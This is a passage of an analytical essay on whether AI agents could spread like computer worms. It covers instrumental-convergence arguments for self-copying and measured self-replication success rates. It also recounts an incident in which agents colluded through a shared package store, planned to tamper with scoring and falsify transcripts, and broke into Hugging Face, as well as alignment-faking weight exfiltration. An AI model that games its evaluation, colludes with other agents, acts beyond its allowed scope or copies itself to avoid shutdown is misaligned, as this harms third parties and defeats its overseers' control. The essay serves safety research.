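Limits that the agent cannot change are a better basis for a ceiling on damage than a list of its permissions. AISI now recommends restricting in advance how far an agent could go if it exceeded its task, and is adding finer controls on network access to its simulated networks. But these limits can fail. In the December test, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the machines meant to block access to them. A ceiling calculated from the network's design would have left those services out.

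## Whether spreading comes from an author or from the agent's own goals

The 2003 worm taxonomy has a category for attackers because, as Weaver and colleagues put it, "worms are ultimately written by humans". If fewer people wanted to write worms, there would be fewer worms, even if software stayed just as vulnerable.

Some motives for spreading malware are easier to remove than others. A student designed ILOVEYOU and proposed it as a thesis project before its release, and a teacher might have steered that student elsewhere. Spammers wanted the mail relays that came with Sobig, so cutting off their income would have made the relays less attractive. Yaha's unknown creators claimed to support Indian causes and used the worm to flood Pakistani government websites, and no security team could have settled the dispute between India and Pakistan.

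In all these cases, a person wanted the worm to spread, and the code carried out that intention. An agent might instead copy itself because copies would help it with a task. The person who assigned the task may not have thought about copying, so deterring malware authors would not help.

### From a chess robot to a reason for copying

The best-known argument that an agent's own goals could lead it to spread is in AI researcher Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Omohundro imagines a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. He argues that unless its designers take special precautions, it will resist being turned off, break into other machines and make copies of itself. The robot would value these actions only as ways to play more chess.

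The argument has five steps:

1. The agent has a goal that will take some time to achieve.
2. It is more likely to achieve the goal if it is still running tomorrow.
3. It therefore has a reason to guard against anything that could stop it, such as an administrator or a failed disk.
4. A copy on another machine could continue if the original stopped, so the agent has a reason to make one.
5. Copies need computers, so the agent has a reason to get computers, or money to pay for them.

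The fourth step matters most for a comparison with worms. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, points out that damage usually happens in one place, so an agent would want its copies far apart to make losing any one of them less serious. He adds that an agent could create "proxy agents", different systems that pursue the same goal. An agent could make one by installing an open-weight model, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on instructions from Air and colleagues.

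An article in Scientific American makes a similar argument about a robot sent to fetch coffee, which cannot fetch it if it has been disabled. On this account, a machine's drive to preserve itself follows from having any goal at all, and is neither innate nor put there by people. This directly challenges the idea that the drive to spread must come from an author.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general thesis its usual name, instrumental convergence. It holds that certain means, including self-preservation and resources, would help with many final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For software, self-preservation need not mean protecting one particular running program, because the original can stop without much loss if an exact duplicate has the same goal.

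Omohundro defines these "drives" as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He therefore accepts that designers could prevent the behaviour, for instance by giving the agent conflicting goals.

### A ten-day task

A simple example shows how large the incentive could be. Suppose an agent has a task that takes ten days, and each day there is a 5% chance that something shuts it down. It survives all ten days with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If it makes copies at the start, each copy can finish the task alone, and shutdowns strike them independently, the chance that at least one of n copies survives is

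1 − (1 − 0.95¹⁰)ⁿ

| Copies, including the original | Chance that at least one survives | Gain from the last copy added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.04 |

With three copies, the chance of failure falls from about 40% to about 6%. An agent that cared only about finishing the task would have a good reason to make them, even if nobody had mentioned copying.

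The agent would also have a reason to stop copying itself. The fourth copy adds only four percentage points to its chance of success, so if making each copy were as bad for the agent as losing five points, it would stop at three. A worm like Slammer has no such limit, because its code makes every copy keep sending itself.

An agent with an open-ended goal, however, might never have enough copies of itself. Omohundro's chess robot aims to win as many games as possible, and two robots can play more games than one. Copies would therefore help the agent achieve more, as well as insuring it against shutdown.

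### When the incentive disappears

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, including the length of the task. At the same rate of shutdown, an agent with a one-hour task has a 99.8% chance of finishing, so copies could raise that chance by at most 0.2 percentage points. The replications that Air and colleagues timed took 30 to 60 minutes each, so making one copy could take as long as the task itself.

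The example also assumes that the agent regards shutdown as failure. Let finishing the task be worth 1 to the agent, and being shut down be worth s. If P is the chance of finishing, the expected value is

P + (1 − P)s

Moving from one copy to three raises P by 0.34, so it raises the expected value by 0.34 × (1 − s). The agent gains the full 0.34 if s is 0 and nothing if s is 1. If s is 0.9, it gains only 0.03, and a small drawback would be enough to deter it.

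This suggests a way to design safer agents, but the value of s has to be right. If s were more than 1, the agent would have a reason to get itself shut down. If s were 1, it would have no preference between finishing and being shut down, so it might do little to finish.

Finally, copying may attract attention. If the attempt has more than a 36% chance of leading an administrator to notice and shut down every copy at once, the agent is less likely to survive with three copies than alone. The copies may also share a weakness. An agent whose copies all use one provider's interface can lose all of them when the provider cancels one key. If three of the five percentage points of daily risk came from events that remove every copy at once, the probability that at least one of three copies survives would be 0.73 instead of 0.94.

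An agent with the same weights and scaffold could have a good reason to copy itself during one job and none during the next. An analyst could tell from the Slammer worm's code that it would spread, but to predict whether an agent would copy itself, the analyst would need to know its task, its chance of being stopped, and how much weight it gave to each.

### What the theorems prove

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, describes the early arguments as intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical, and offers formal models to support them. Alexander Turner and colleagues produced the best-known mathematical results later, in 2021.

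Their theorems rest on a kind of counting. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and later choose among three others. If we know nothing about its preferences, each of the four states is equally likely to be its favourite. Staying on is then the better first move in three cases out of four, because it leaves more states available.

Turner and colleagues proved general versions of this for Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. When an environment has certain symmetries, most reward functions (the formulas that score outcomes) make it optimal for an agent to keep more options open. Many environments in which the agent can be shut down have those symmetries.

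These theorems show what behaviour would best serve a reward function, not what a trained language model will do. "Most" also refers to a count of possible reward functions, and developers do not pick one at random. The theorems are not about copying, so applying them to it would require showing that a copy gives the agent access to outcomes it could not otherwise reach. That seems plausible when the agent faces shutdown and much less plausible when it doesn't.

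The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that theorems of this kind do not establish that artificial agents are likely to seek power over humanity, although people use them to support that claim. Showing that an agent would keep its options open in a mathematical model is a much weaker result. An agent could keep its options open by saving a file or putting off an irreversible decision.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

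In a 2023 draft, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to an earlier part of the argument by distinguishing what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. He writes that a billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. Similarly, the five steps above show that copies could be useful to an agent, but not that it would go to the trouble of making them.

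One reply is that a very capable agent would have to give up much less to get money, computers and copies. Gallow answers that what counts as giving something up depends on what the agent wants, so this reply assumes something about its desires. His answer is fair for a mind we know nothing about, but less convincing for an agent with a deadline and a limited computing budget, because we know fairly well what some of its sacrifices would be.

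Gallow then tests the thesis with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes, for the sake of argument, that her desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. She gives each possible world a number for how well it satisfies her. The draw favours no world over any other, and her number for one world is independent of her numbers for the others.

If Sia makes a single choice, she is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options, even if one protects her and the other ends her existence. If she can care about the choice itself as well as its results, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing each of three options, and at least a 12.5% chance of choosing each of four. But Gallow finds that, on a slightly stronger assumption about how her desires are distributed, Sia is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. He also finds that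 in many simple cases she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them.

Another bias appears when Sia makes a series of choices. Suppose a new prize is available each day, and the game ends when she takes one. If there are ten prizes and she has to take one, nine of her ten possible plans begin with waiting. She is therefore likely to wait on the first day, because waiting leaves her more choices. This is close to Turner and colleagues' result, so the two sides agree on more than one might expect.

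But Gallow finds no general bias toward survival. He says that if Sia is a new and disruptive kind of agent, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her existence. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

His assumption that Sia's desires for different worlds are independent is open to doubt. People who like one state of affairs usually like very similar ones, and an agent trained to complete software projects would probably value many similar worlds in which a project was complete. If an agent's desires are related in this way, staying in operation might help it satisfy many of them at once.

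That reply weakens Gallow's conclusion, but it also weakens any argument from "most possible goals". Real agents get their goals from training and instructions, so the relevant question is whether those particular goals make copying worthwhile. The ten-day example does not depend on random desires. By contrast, in Gallow's own example of a short task, Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, so gathering resources would only delay the milk.

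### Three narrower objections

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that Omohundro's chess example makes no sense. A chess program searches through chess moves, and its goal has meaning only within that search. Disabling an off switch is not a chess move, so the program would never find it, however much computing power it had.

This is a good objection to the example for ordinary chess programs. It applies much less to an agent with a command line, because such an agent can start another copy of a program. The scaffold has already extended the agent's search to include actions on the computer it runs on.

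Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and argues that Bostrom's argument requires an answer to that question. In the ten-day example, promoting a goal means raising the probability of achieving it. The third copy then promotes the goal, and so does the fourth, even if the fourth is hardly worth making. If every small increase counted, an agent would have reasons to do almost anything.

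The 2025 paper *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. This weakens the case for goal preservation, one item on Bostrom's list, more than it weakens the argument for copying. Even if an agent could later abandon a goal without being irrational, it could still see copies as a good way to achieve that goal while it has it.

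### Copies that fail to stop

Spreading can also continue without any author or agent wanting it to, because copies that fail to stop outlast copies that stop on time.

Some worms, such as Welchia, have a built-in end date. The worm's author can still decide to continue, and InformIT reports that a new variant of Welchia appeared in late February 2004 to run for three more months. But if a bug or an outsider's change disables the end date in some copies, those copies keep running after the others stop, whatever the author wants.

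Suppose 1,000 copies of a program are set to shut down on the same day, but the shutdown code is broken in ten of them. On that day, 990 stop. If the remaining ten double in number every day and pass on the fault, there are 1,280 copies a week later, and none of them will expire. Nobody designed this population to last, and the copies had no goal of surviving, but an observer who saw only this population might infer one or the other.

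Natural selection can favor copies that last longer or spread faster, but only if copies differ in these ways and pass the differences on. Exact copying produces little variation, although a bug or an outsider's change can still create a new variant. AI agents have more ways to vary. They can rewrite their prompts, and the Toronto worm could change its own code. *The AI Risk Spectrum* predicts evolutionary pressure among such copies. This pressure would not require the copies to have a long-term plan.

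Selection cannot explain the first copy, though, because something must be making copies before some can outlast others. Selection is better at explaining why an outbreak continues after its author has lost interest, or why agents that made copies for a limited purpose leave some behind. Nobody seems to have documented a population of AI agents evolving this way outside a laboratory.

Defenders would also need a different remedy if copies kept running past their end date because the code that stops them was faulty. They could make copies expire unless an outside system renews their permission to run. A faulty copy could not renew its own permission, provided that it could not alter that system. This would be more useful than deterring authors, which would not stop copies already running, or choosing the agent's goal well, which would not fix the faulty code.

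### Agents under operational pressure

Evidence about real agents is limited. The September 2025 study *Dive into the Agent Matrix* tested 21 models for replication that nobody had directly requested. The tests took place in simulated production environments, with tasks such as balancing a service's workload or keeping it running under threat of termination. More than half of the models scored above the study's threshold for a risk of uncontrolled replication.

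These tests are better evidence about where spreading comes from than a test that tells a model to copy itself. They show that a task and a difficult situation can be enough to produce more copies than the user wanted, without anyone writing a spreading routine or giving the agent a goal of multiplying.

However, starting extra instances is weak evidence that an agent wants to survive. It is a normal way to handle a heavy workload, and an agent that starts too many may have misjudged the demand. Human administrators also pay for more servers than they need. When a service is threatened with shutdown, keeping it running is the agent's job and also keeps the agent running. We therefore can't determine from the number of extra copies whether the agent misjudged demand, was doing its job, or was trying to survive.

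The Toronto worm raises the same problem. It arranged restarts that its authors had not programmed, but it did so to pursue the aim they had given it. This fits Papernot's position that such a worm still has a human behind it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The most detailed evidence comes from an accident at OpenAI in July 2026, when about 700 of its agents attacked Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

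OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of security tasks. Each agent had to exploit a specified vulnerability in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the specified way. Agents assigned these programs could not succeed honestly, and many began looking for a way to cheat.

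The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they installed software through the same package store, Artifactory. On 8 July, one of them began leaving messages there as directory names. More than 50 agents joined in within a few hours, and about 1,200 over the following days.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag not obtained through the intended vulnerability, so instead of simply submitting the flags, they looked for ways to replace the target programs, falsify their transcripts or tamper with the scoring. One agent coordinated much of this work by assigning jobs to hundreds of others.

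The agents targeted Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the Internet. The next day, agents uploaded malicious datasets, ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and moved further into its systems. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined.

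Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to understand the scorer, rather than to steal answers. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. They also didn't need the attack to cheat, since OpenAI had apparently never switched on the transcript check, and the calculated flags would have passed.

No one told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions limited them to the specified vulnerability, and Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. Weaver and colleagues' category for attackers has no good entry for this case. People at OpenAI launched the agents and chose the tasks, but their motive was to measure the models' abilities.

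The incident is not an example of self-replication, though. The number of agents grew because OpenAI launched more batches, and the published findings do not describe agents copying their weights or starting new instances of themselves. The agents passed on information, requests and tools. For example, a method of disguising commands in a transcript spread through the message board, and about 7% of the agents used it. The incident shows that a large, coordinated attack can come from agents pursuing a task, but this is only part of what the fourth view claims.

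### Agents that gave up their own runs

Several agents endangered their own runs, which a drive to survive should have made them protect. Wijk and colleagues describe "self-risking experiments", in which agents risked failing their tasks to get information for the others. Some volunteered to take down their own target programs, although they would almost certainly fail if the experiment didn't work. Others crashed or ended their runs while testing ideas about the scorer.

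A few agents set up "trip-wires" that would send information back to the message board after the agents had submitted their answers and stopped running. In a malware taxonomy, code that keeps working after its owner has gone looks like persistence, but these trip-wires preserved information about the scorer and did not keep the agent running. Some agents also tried to make their containers reset, which would have erased recent evidence of cheating but also returned their memories to an earlier state.

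This behaviour was less selfless than it may seem. The coordinating agent had recruiters look for agents with little of their budget left. Recruiters also told some agents that they had nothing to lose because they had already seen a flag they were not supposed to know. Such an agent could give up its run without much reducing its own chance of success.

Instrumental convergence also allows an agent to sacrifice itself. Omohundro says that losing one copy matters less when there are many. If agents share a goal, one of them may promote it best by stopping. He still expects each copy to usually preserve itself, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of any other agent's. The Hugging Face agents do not fit that prediction very well, at least when they had little left to gain for themselves.

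Training may explain some of this more directly. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. An OpenAI researcher told the team that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but investigating that was outside the scope of the team's work. A habit of accepting requests from other agents could spread an attack even if no agent had worked out that it needed allies.

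The LessWrong edition of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* describes an agent that decided not to take part and called the activity malicious. That agent had access to the same message board, so the task and the opportunity did not make participation inevitable.

These findings have important limits. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents in the attack used the same model. They found that the model's reviews often favored the agent under review, and they could not rule out deception. They also couldn't run new tests on the internal research model behind the other 95%. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed on its questions with the investigators and could redact non-public information. The investigators say that, except where they note it, no redaction removed anything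 important to their conclusions.

### Finishing a task and staying in existence

A trained drive to finish a task and a drive to survive can produce the same behaviour for a long time, because both give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown in the middle of a job. The behaviour differs once the job is done, or when the agent can best complete it by shutting down.

| Situation | An agent that wants to finish its task | An agent that wants to survive |
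|---|---|---|
| Shutdown threatens an unfinished task | May resist or make a copy | May resist or make a copy |
| The task is complete | Has no further reason to continue | Still has a reason to continue |
| Another system can finish the task as well | Can hand over the work and stop | Still has a reason to continue |
| Ending its run would help with the task | Has a reason to end it | Has a reason to avoid ending it |

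Most of the evidence so far falls in the first row, where both explanations predict the same behaviour. The experiments in which agents put themselves at risk come closest to the last row. Their results favour a drive to complete tasks, or to help others cheat on them, but don't rule out a weaker wish to survive that the agents set aside. A better test would give an agent that has finished its task a chance to copy itself, with no reward for doing so.

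An agent without any wish to survive could still be dangerous. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot. If someone tells an agent to keep a service running indefinitely, the second row never applies, and the agent may have as much reason to avoid shutdown as one that values its own existence. METR's rogue replication model also does not depend on whether an agent values survival for its own sake, since an agent that earns money and copies itself to serve some other goal would be just as hard to stop.

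The difference affects how a developer could remove the motive. If an agent copies itself only to finish a task, its developer can shorten the task, cancel it or give the agent a way to report that it is impossible. OpenAI could have removed much of the reason to cheat on ExploitGym by taking out the tasks that nobody could solve. An agent that valued its own survival would still have a reason to spread after those changes.

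## Whether the capabilities come apart when they are tested

An agent with a reason to copy itself may still be unable to. Some conventional worms lacked whole functions; Slammer, for example, had no payload. If the malware template also fits agents, some agents should succeed at certain tasks and fail at others, for example by breaking into a server but failing to run a model on it. Several research groups have tested such tasks separately. Most of the tasks involve propagation, a few involve persistence and none involve a payload, so the results are better evidence about the steps of propagation than about the template as a whole.

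### RepliBench

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills an AI needs to replicate itself. According to Air and colleagues, it covers four areas: obtaining resources, exfiltrating model weights, deploying a copy on new computing power, and persisting there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families.

The scoring was lenient because an agent passes a task if at least one of ten attempts works, a measure called pass@10. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to work, an agent that fails fourteen out of fifteen attempts could still score about 50%. That might be good enough for a worm that can keep trying, but not for an agent that a defender would shut down after its first mistake.

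According to Air and colleagues, the institute's measure of replication ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. If the 60% is an average over separate tasks, it could describe very different agents. One might always pass 12 of 20 tasks and always fail the other eight, so it could not complete any plan that needed one of those eight. Another might pass each task 60% of the time, so it would sometimes complete such a plan.

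### Four stages at 70% each

Suppose replication has four stages and an agent completes each one in 70% of runs. If success at each stage is independent of success at the others, the chance of completing all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If the same runs succeed at every stage, the chance is 70%.

If three of ten runs fail at each of the four stages, anywhere from zero to seven runs could pass all four. Seven pass if the same three runs fail every time, and none pass if the twelve failures are spread across all ten runs.

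| How the failures fall | Runs that complete all four stages |
|---|---|
| The same runs fail at every stage | 70% |
| Each stage fails independently | 24% |
| The failures spread as widely as possible | 0% |

All three rows have the same four scores, so we cannot tell from the scores alone which row is right. When researchers test the stages separately, they prepare a fresh starting point for each one, so they learn how well an agent does the third stage, for example, from a clean start. To work out the end-to-end rate, they would need to know how well it does that stage after doing the first two itself.

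An agent that has worked through the earlier stages could do better at the last one than an agent that starts there, because it has already explored the machine. It could also do worse, because it has less room left for the record of its actions. Air and colleagues say that late failures in their own tests typically came from agents running out of this room or from file transfers that took too long.

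To measure the end-to-end rate, researchers have to let each run continue from start to finish and count how many succeed. If they also log each stage, they can see where runs fail. They still can't tell whether some runs are bad at everything, because a run that fails at the second stage never attempts the third. Multiplying the logged stage rates doesn't help either. For the runs with Claude Opus 4.6 discussed below, it gives

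35/36 × 35/35 × 34/35 × 29/34 = 29/36

This is the end-to-end rate, and the multiplication gives this result whether or not the stages are independent. A better experiment would complete the second stage for some of the failed runs and let them continue. If they then did as well as the runs that passed that stage unaided, failures at the two stages would be largely unrelated.

Researchers also need to run each test many times. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), four models each attacked the same target 100 times with the same prompt. The models succeeded between 25 and 85 times, so even the best one sometimes failed at a task it could do. Some failures came from the provider rather than the model, as when Claude's provider returned an "overloaded" error to 91 of 1,135 requests. The test software recorded these errors as refusals until the researchers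 corrected the records.

### Copying with the login supplied

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether 32 open-weight models could copy themselves from start to finish, though the test did not require breaking into a computer. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reports that 11 of the 32 made at least one working copy in ten trials, though the figure is nine in some later passages. Two models, Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, succeeded in seven trials. A much smaller model, with about 14 billion parameters, succeeded in three.

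The researchers divided the job into four milestones: getting access to a second machine, transferring the files, starting the model there, and starting the agent software. The second machine was a container, an isolated environment on the same physical server. In the prompt, the researchers told the agent to replicate itself and gave it the login details but no procedure. They had also left some required software off the agent's list, so the agent had to work out what was missing. A trial counted as a success if the model and the agent software were both running in the new container and answered a greeting.

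Models with higher scores on LiveBench, a general benchmark, replicated more often. The correlation was 0.694, so general ability accounts for roughly half of the variation in success between models (0.694² ≈ 0.48). None of the models that scored below 39 succeeded. That threshold is uncertain, because a model that succeeds 20% of the time has about an 11% chance of failing ten trials in a row.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that stronger models could do only a few replication-related tasks. The Fudan researchers attribute the difference largely to scaffolding that did not bring out everything the companies' models could do. But they describe their own scaffold inconsistently. The paper calls it generic, with no special design for dangerous capabilities, while Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication* describes it as "optimized" to get as much as possible out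 of the model.

The tasks differed too. At the access stage, OpenAI's test involved a Bitcoin wallet and Google DeepMind's involved a commercial cloud service, whereas the Fudan agents only had to use a login they already had. The paper calls its milestone "resource acquisition", but it is much easier than METR's version, in which the agent has to earn or steal the money for its computing power. An agent could therefore reach the paper's milestone with no chance of reaching METR's.

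The LessWrong post *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* responds to an earlier paper by the Fudan group. It accepts that the agents replicated onto other file systems, and calls for tightly controlled experiments that test models of varying ability and measure what different scaffolds contribute. The 32-model study varied the model but kept the same scaffold, so its results cannot settle the disagreement with OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

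### From 6% to 81%

Air and colleagues also tested whether agents could break in. Their agents had to take control of a vulnerable server, transfer a model's weights to it and get the model to answer requests there. The table shows the share of runs that reached each stage, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Weights copied | Runs | Full control of the server | Weights transferred | Model software started | Working copy |
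|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 37 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 47 | 96% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 85 | 91% | 26% | 1% | 0% |
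| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 | 94% | 81% | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 | 64% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 25 | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 81% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% | 33% |

The rise from 6% to 81% took three versions of Claude Opus, released over nine months. Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 had only 36 runs each, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the rise is far too large to be chance. The 95% confidence intervals are about 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and about 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6.

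All of this improvement came in the steps after the model had taken control of the server. Opus 4 took control in all 36 runs but made a working copy in only two, usually because it failed to transfer the weights. Opus 4.5 mostly solved that problem and started the model software in 26 runs, but the copy answered in only six. Opus 4.6 mostly solved that problem too. So in 2025 a model could be excellent at one part of propagation and very poor at another, but by early 2026 its successor was good at both.

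Leaving out refusals makes sense when measuring what a model can do, but it makes some models look more dangerous than they would be in use. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it made a working copy in only 15% of all attempts. Opus 4.6 refused in four of its 40 runs. Air and colleagues found that refusals were inconsistent and depended on how the prompt described the task, which makes them a weak barrier against someone willing to rewrite the prompt.

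### Copying itself and installing another model

Opus 4.6 had no access to its own weights, so the 81% is the rate at which it installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The highest rate for a model copying its own weights was 33%, by Qwen3.6-27B.

The difference matters most for the next generation of copies. Suppose Opus 4.6 makes 100 attempts and installs 81 Qwen models, each of which then makes one attempt. At Qwen's rate of 19%, those 81 would produce about 15 further copies, whereas 81 copies of Opus would install about 66. We therefore can't infer much from the 81% rate about how such an outbreak would grow after its first step.

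Even 19% may overestimate how often copying succeeds at later steps. Air and colleagues saved the state of servers on which Qwen3.5-122B had successfully installed itself, then had the new copies attack further targets with different flaws. The share of runs that gained full control of a target rose from 64% at the first step to 94% at the second and 96% at the third, while the share that produced a working copy fell from 19% to 9% and then 6%. The later targets may have been easier to break into, but the break-in rates alone would still have led readers to expect copying to succeed more often at each step.

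If each step had an independent 33% chance of success, a three-server chain like the one Qwen3.6-27B completed would succeed about once in 27 attempts. That one success is good evidence that such a chain can happen, but it is not enough to estimate how often.

### Why a simulated outbreak is an upper limit

Air and colleagues also offer an interactive simulator that calculates how far such copies could spread. The user sets the number of targets, network speed, length of time and success rate.

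The growth is compound. In the simplest version, each copy makes one attempt per round with probability p of success, and an outbreak that starts from one copy has on average

(1 + p)ⁿ

copies after n rounds. If a round takes an hour, a success rate of 33% gives nearly 1,000 copies after a day, 19% gives about 65, and 6% gives about four. The first of these uses Qwen3.6-27B's rate without its refusals. Counting its refusals as failures lowers the rate to 27% and the total to about 320, so a modest change in p removes two-thirds of the copies.

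A calculation like this assumes that every copy can immediately find another machine that is vulnerable, reachable and equipped with a suitable GPU. Air and colleagues, whose agents did not have to search for a target, think finding such machines would probably be the main bottleneck for replication outside the laboratory. The calculation also assumes that later targets are no harder than the first and that nobody removes any copies. On a real network, agents would compromise the easiest machines first, leaving fewer easy targets after each success.

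The results are an upper limit for the models and methods in the experiment, and later models could exceed them. A copy could also attack several machines at once, which the simple formula does not account for.

### What the researchers made easy

The near-perfect break-in rates in the table are largely due to how weak the targets were. Each had one easily exploited flaw and none of the defences a company would normally have. An agent that exploited the flaw could also find login details for the whole server, which real web applications rarely expose in this way. Opus 4's perfect score therefore shows only that it could break into a deliberately weak server, so we can't infer that breaking in is generally easier than copying.

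Guan and colleagues built a worm with ready-made tools for copying, and it failed mostly at breaking in. The Fudan agents did not have to break in. Which step looks hardest depends partly on which step the researchers made easy, so comparing weak points across studies is not a good way to find out which abilities agents lack.

Air and colleagues also told the agents to copy themselves and not to stop until the new model was working, so the test does not show whether an agent without those instructions would start at all or would give up after a few errors. They report that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as measured ability rose to 60%.

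Models have sometimes tried to copy themselves with less prompting. The Fudan paper describes successful cases in which an agent working on something else noticed that people intended to shut it down, and copied itself. Air and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% of trials without that training. An agent's willingness to copy itself can therefore change a great deal while its ability stays much the same.

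### Whether the parts rise together

Opus 4 broke in every time but rarely made a copy. One general ability would produce the same result if copying were the harder task, so this doesn't show that breaking in and copying are separate abilities. To show that, we would need two models with opposite strengths, one better at breaking in and the other better at copying.

The results include two such pairs. In one, Qwen3.6-35B took control of the server more often than Qwen3.6-27B (81% vs. 58%) but made working copies less often (13% vs. 33%). Both models had the same target, hardware and scaffold. Much of the gap in copying arose because the larger model often failed to launch the second agent that was supposed to do the copying, so the gap may reflect difficulty using a second agent more than difficulty copying.

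Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 differ within the copying stage. Opus 4.5 started the model software in 26 of 37 runs but got an answer from it in only six, while GPT-5.4 started it in 12 of 36 runs and got an answer in all 12. The samples are small, and GPT-5.4 may only have checked its work more carefully before starting the software. Even so, these results are hard to explain by a single scale on which one model is better at everything.

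Newer models were not always better at each step either. GPT-5.1 transferred the weights in 26% of runs, compared with 43% for GPT-5. Over several releases, though, the weak steps mostly improved, and the Fudan correlation suggests that models with more general ability are better at replication. The capabilities seem to improve together over a year or so, with large gaps between them at any given moment. This fits the fourth view better than the idea of separate modules, because a worm that lacks a module does not gain it unless somebody writes it. The gap between breaking in and copying closed for Claude Opus in nine months, and there is no sign that anyone trained it to do this.

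A defense that depends on an agent lacking an ability may therefore not last. Open-weight models matter most here, because their weights are already available to copy. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, says that autonomous intrusion into a weakly defended company network is no longer confined to a few closed models. If so, one freely available model may soon be able to do both jobs about as well as Opus 4.6, and its copies would be as capable as the original.

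## Whether removing one part still stops the whole

Defenders can seldom remove every part of a worm at once, but the malware taxonomy helps them by identifying parts they can target separately. An update closes the security hole it enters through, police can seize its command server, and a clean-up tool can delete the startup entry that runs it. Some of these measures ended outbreaks of conventional malware, while others only slowed them. Their effect on a self-copying AI agent would depend on which parts the agent could replace.

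### A growth equation for worms

In 2002, Staniford and colleagues published a simple model of how a scanning worm grows. Let a be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has already infected, and let K be the number of machines that one infected machine can find and infect per hour at the start of the outbreak. Then a grows at the rate

da/dt = K a (1 − a)

New infections therefore depend on how fast each copy finds victims (K), how many copies are looking (a), and how many vulnerable machines are left to find (1 − a). If K is 1.8 and the worm has reached 1% of the vulnerable machines, it gains about 1.8 percentage points an hour. At 50% it gains ground at a rate of 45 points an hour, its fastest. At 99% it is back to 1.8, because nearly every attack hits a machine that already has the worm. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

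a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

where t is the time in hours and T is the moment when the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines.

Staniford and colleagues fitted this curve to the hourly number of probes that reached one organisation during the Code Red I outbreak of 19 July 2001, and a K of 1.8 matched the data reasonably well. The worm was programmed to stop spreading at midnight, but machines with inaccurate clocks kept it alive until 1 August, when its code allowed it to spread again. This time K was about 0.7. Since the code was the same, Staniford and colleagues infer that patching had cut the number of vulnerable servers to a little under 40% of what it was, which slowed the worm a great deal but didn't stop it.

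The equation has no term for the payload, so disabling the payload does nothing to slow a worm of this kind. A rogue agent that paid for its copies out of its earnings would be different, because K would then depend on its income. Persistence is missing too, since the model assumes that an infected machine stays infected. To include clean-up, let r be the rate at which defenders clean infected machines, and suppose the cleaned machines are still vulnerable:

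da/dt = K a (1 − a) − r a

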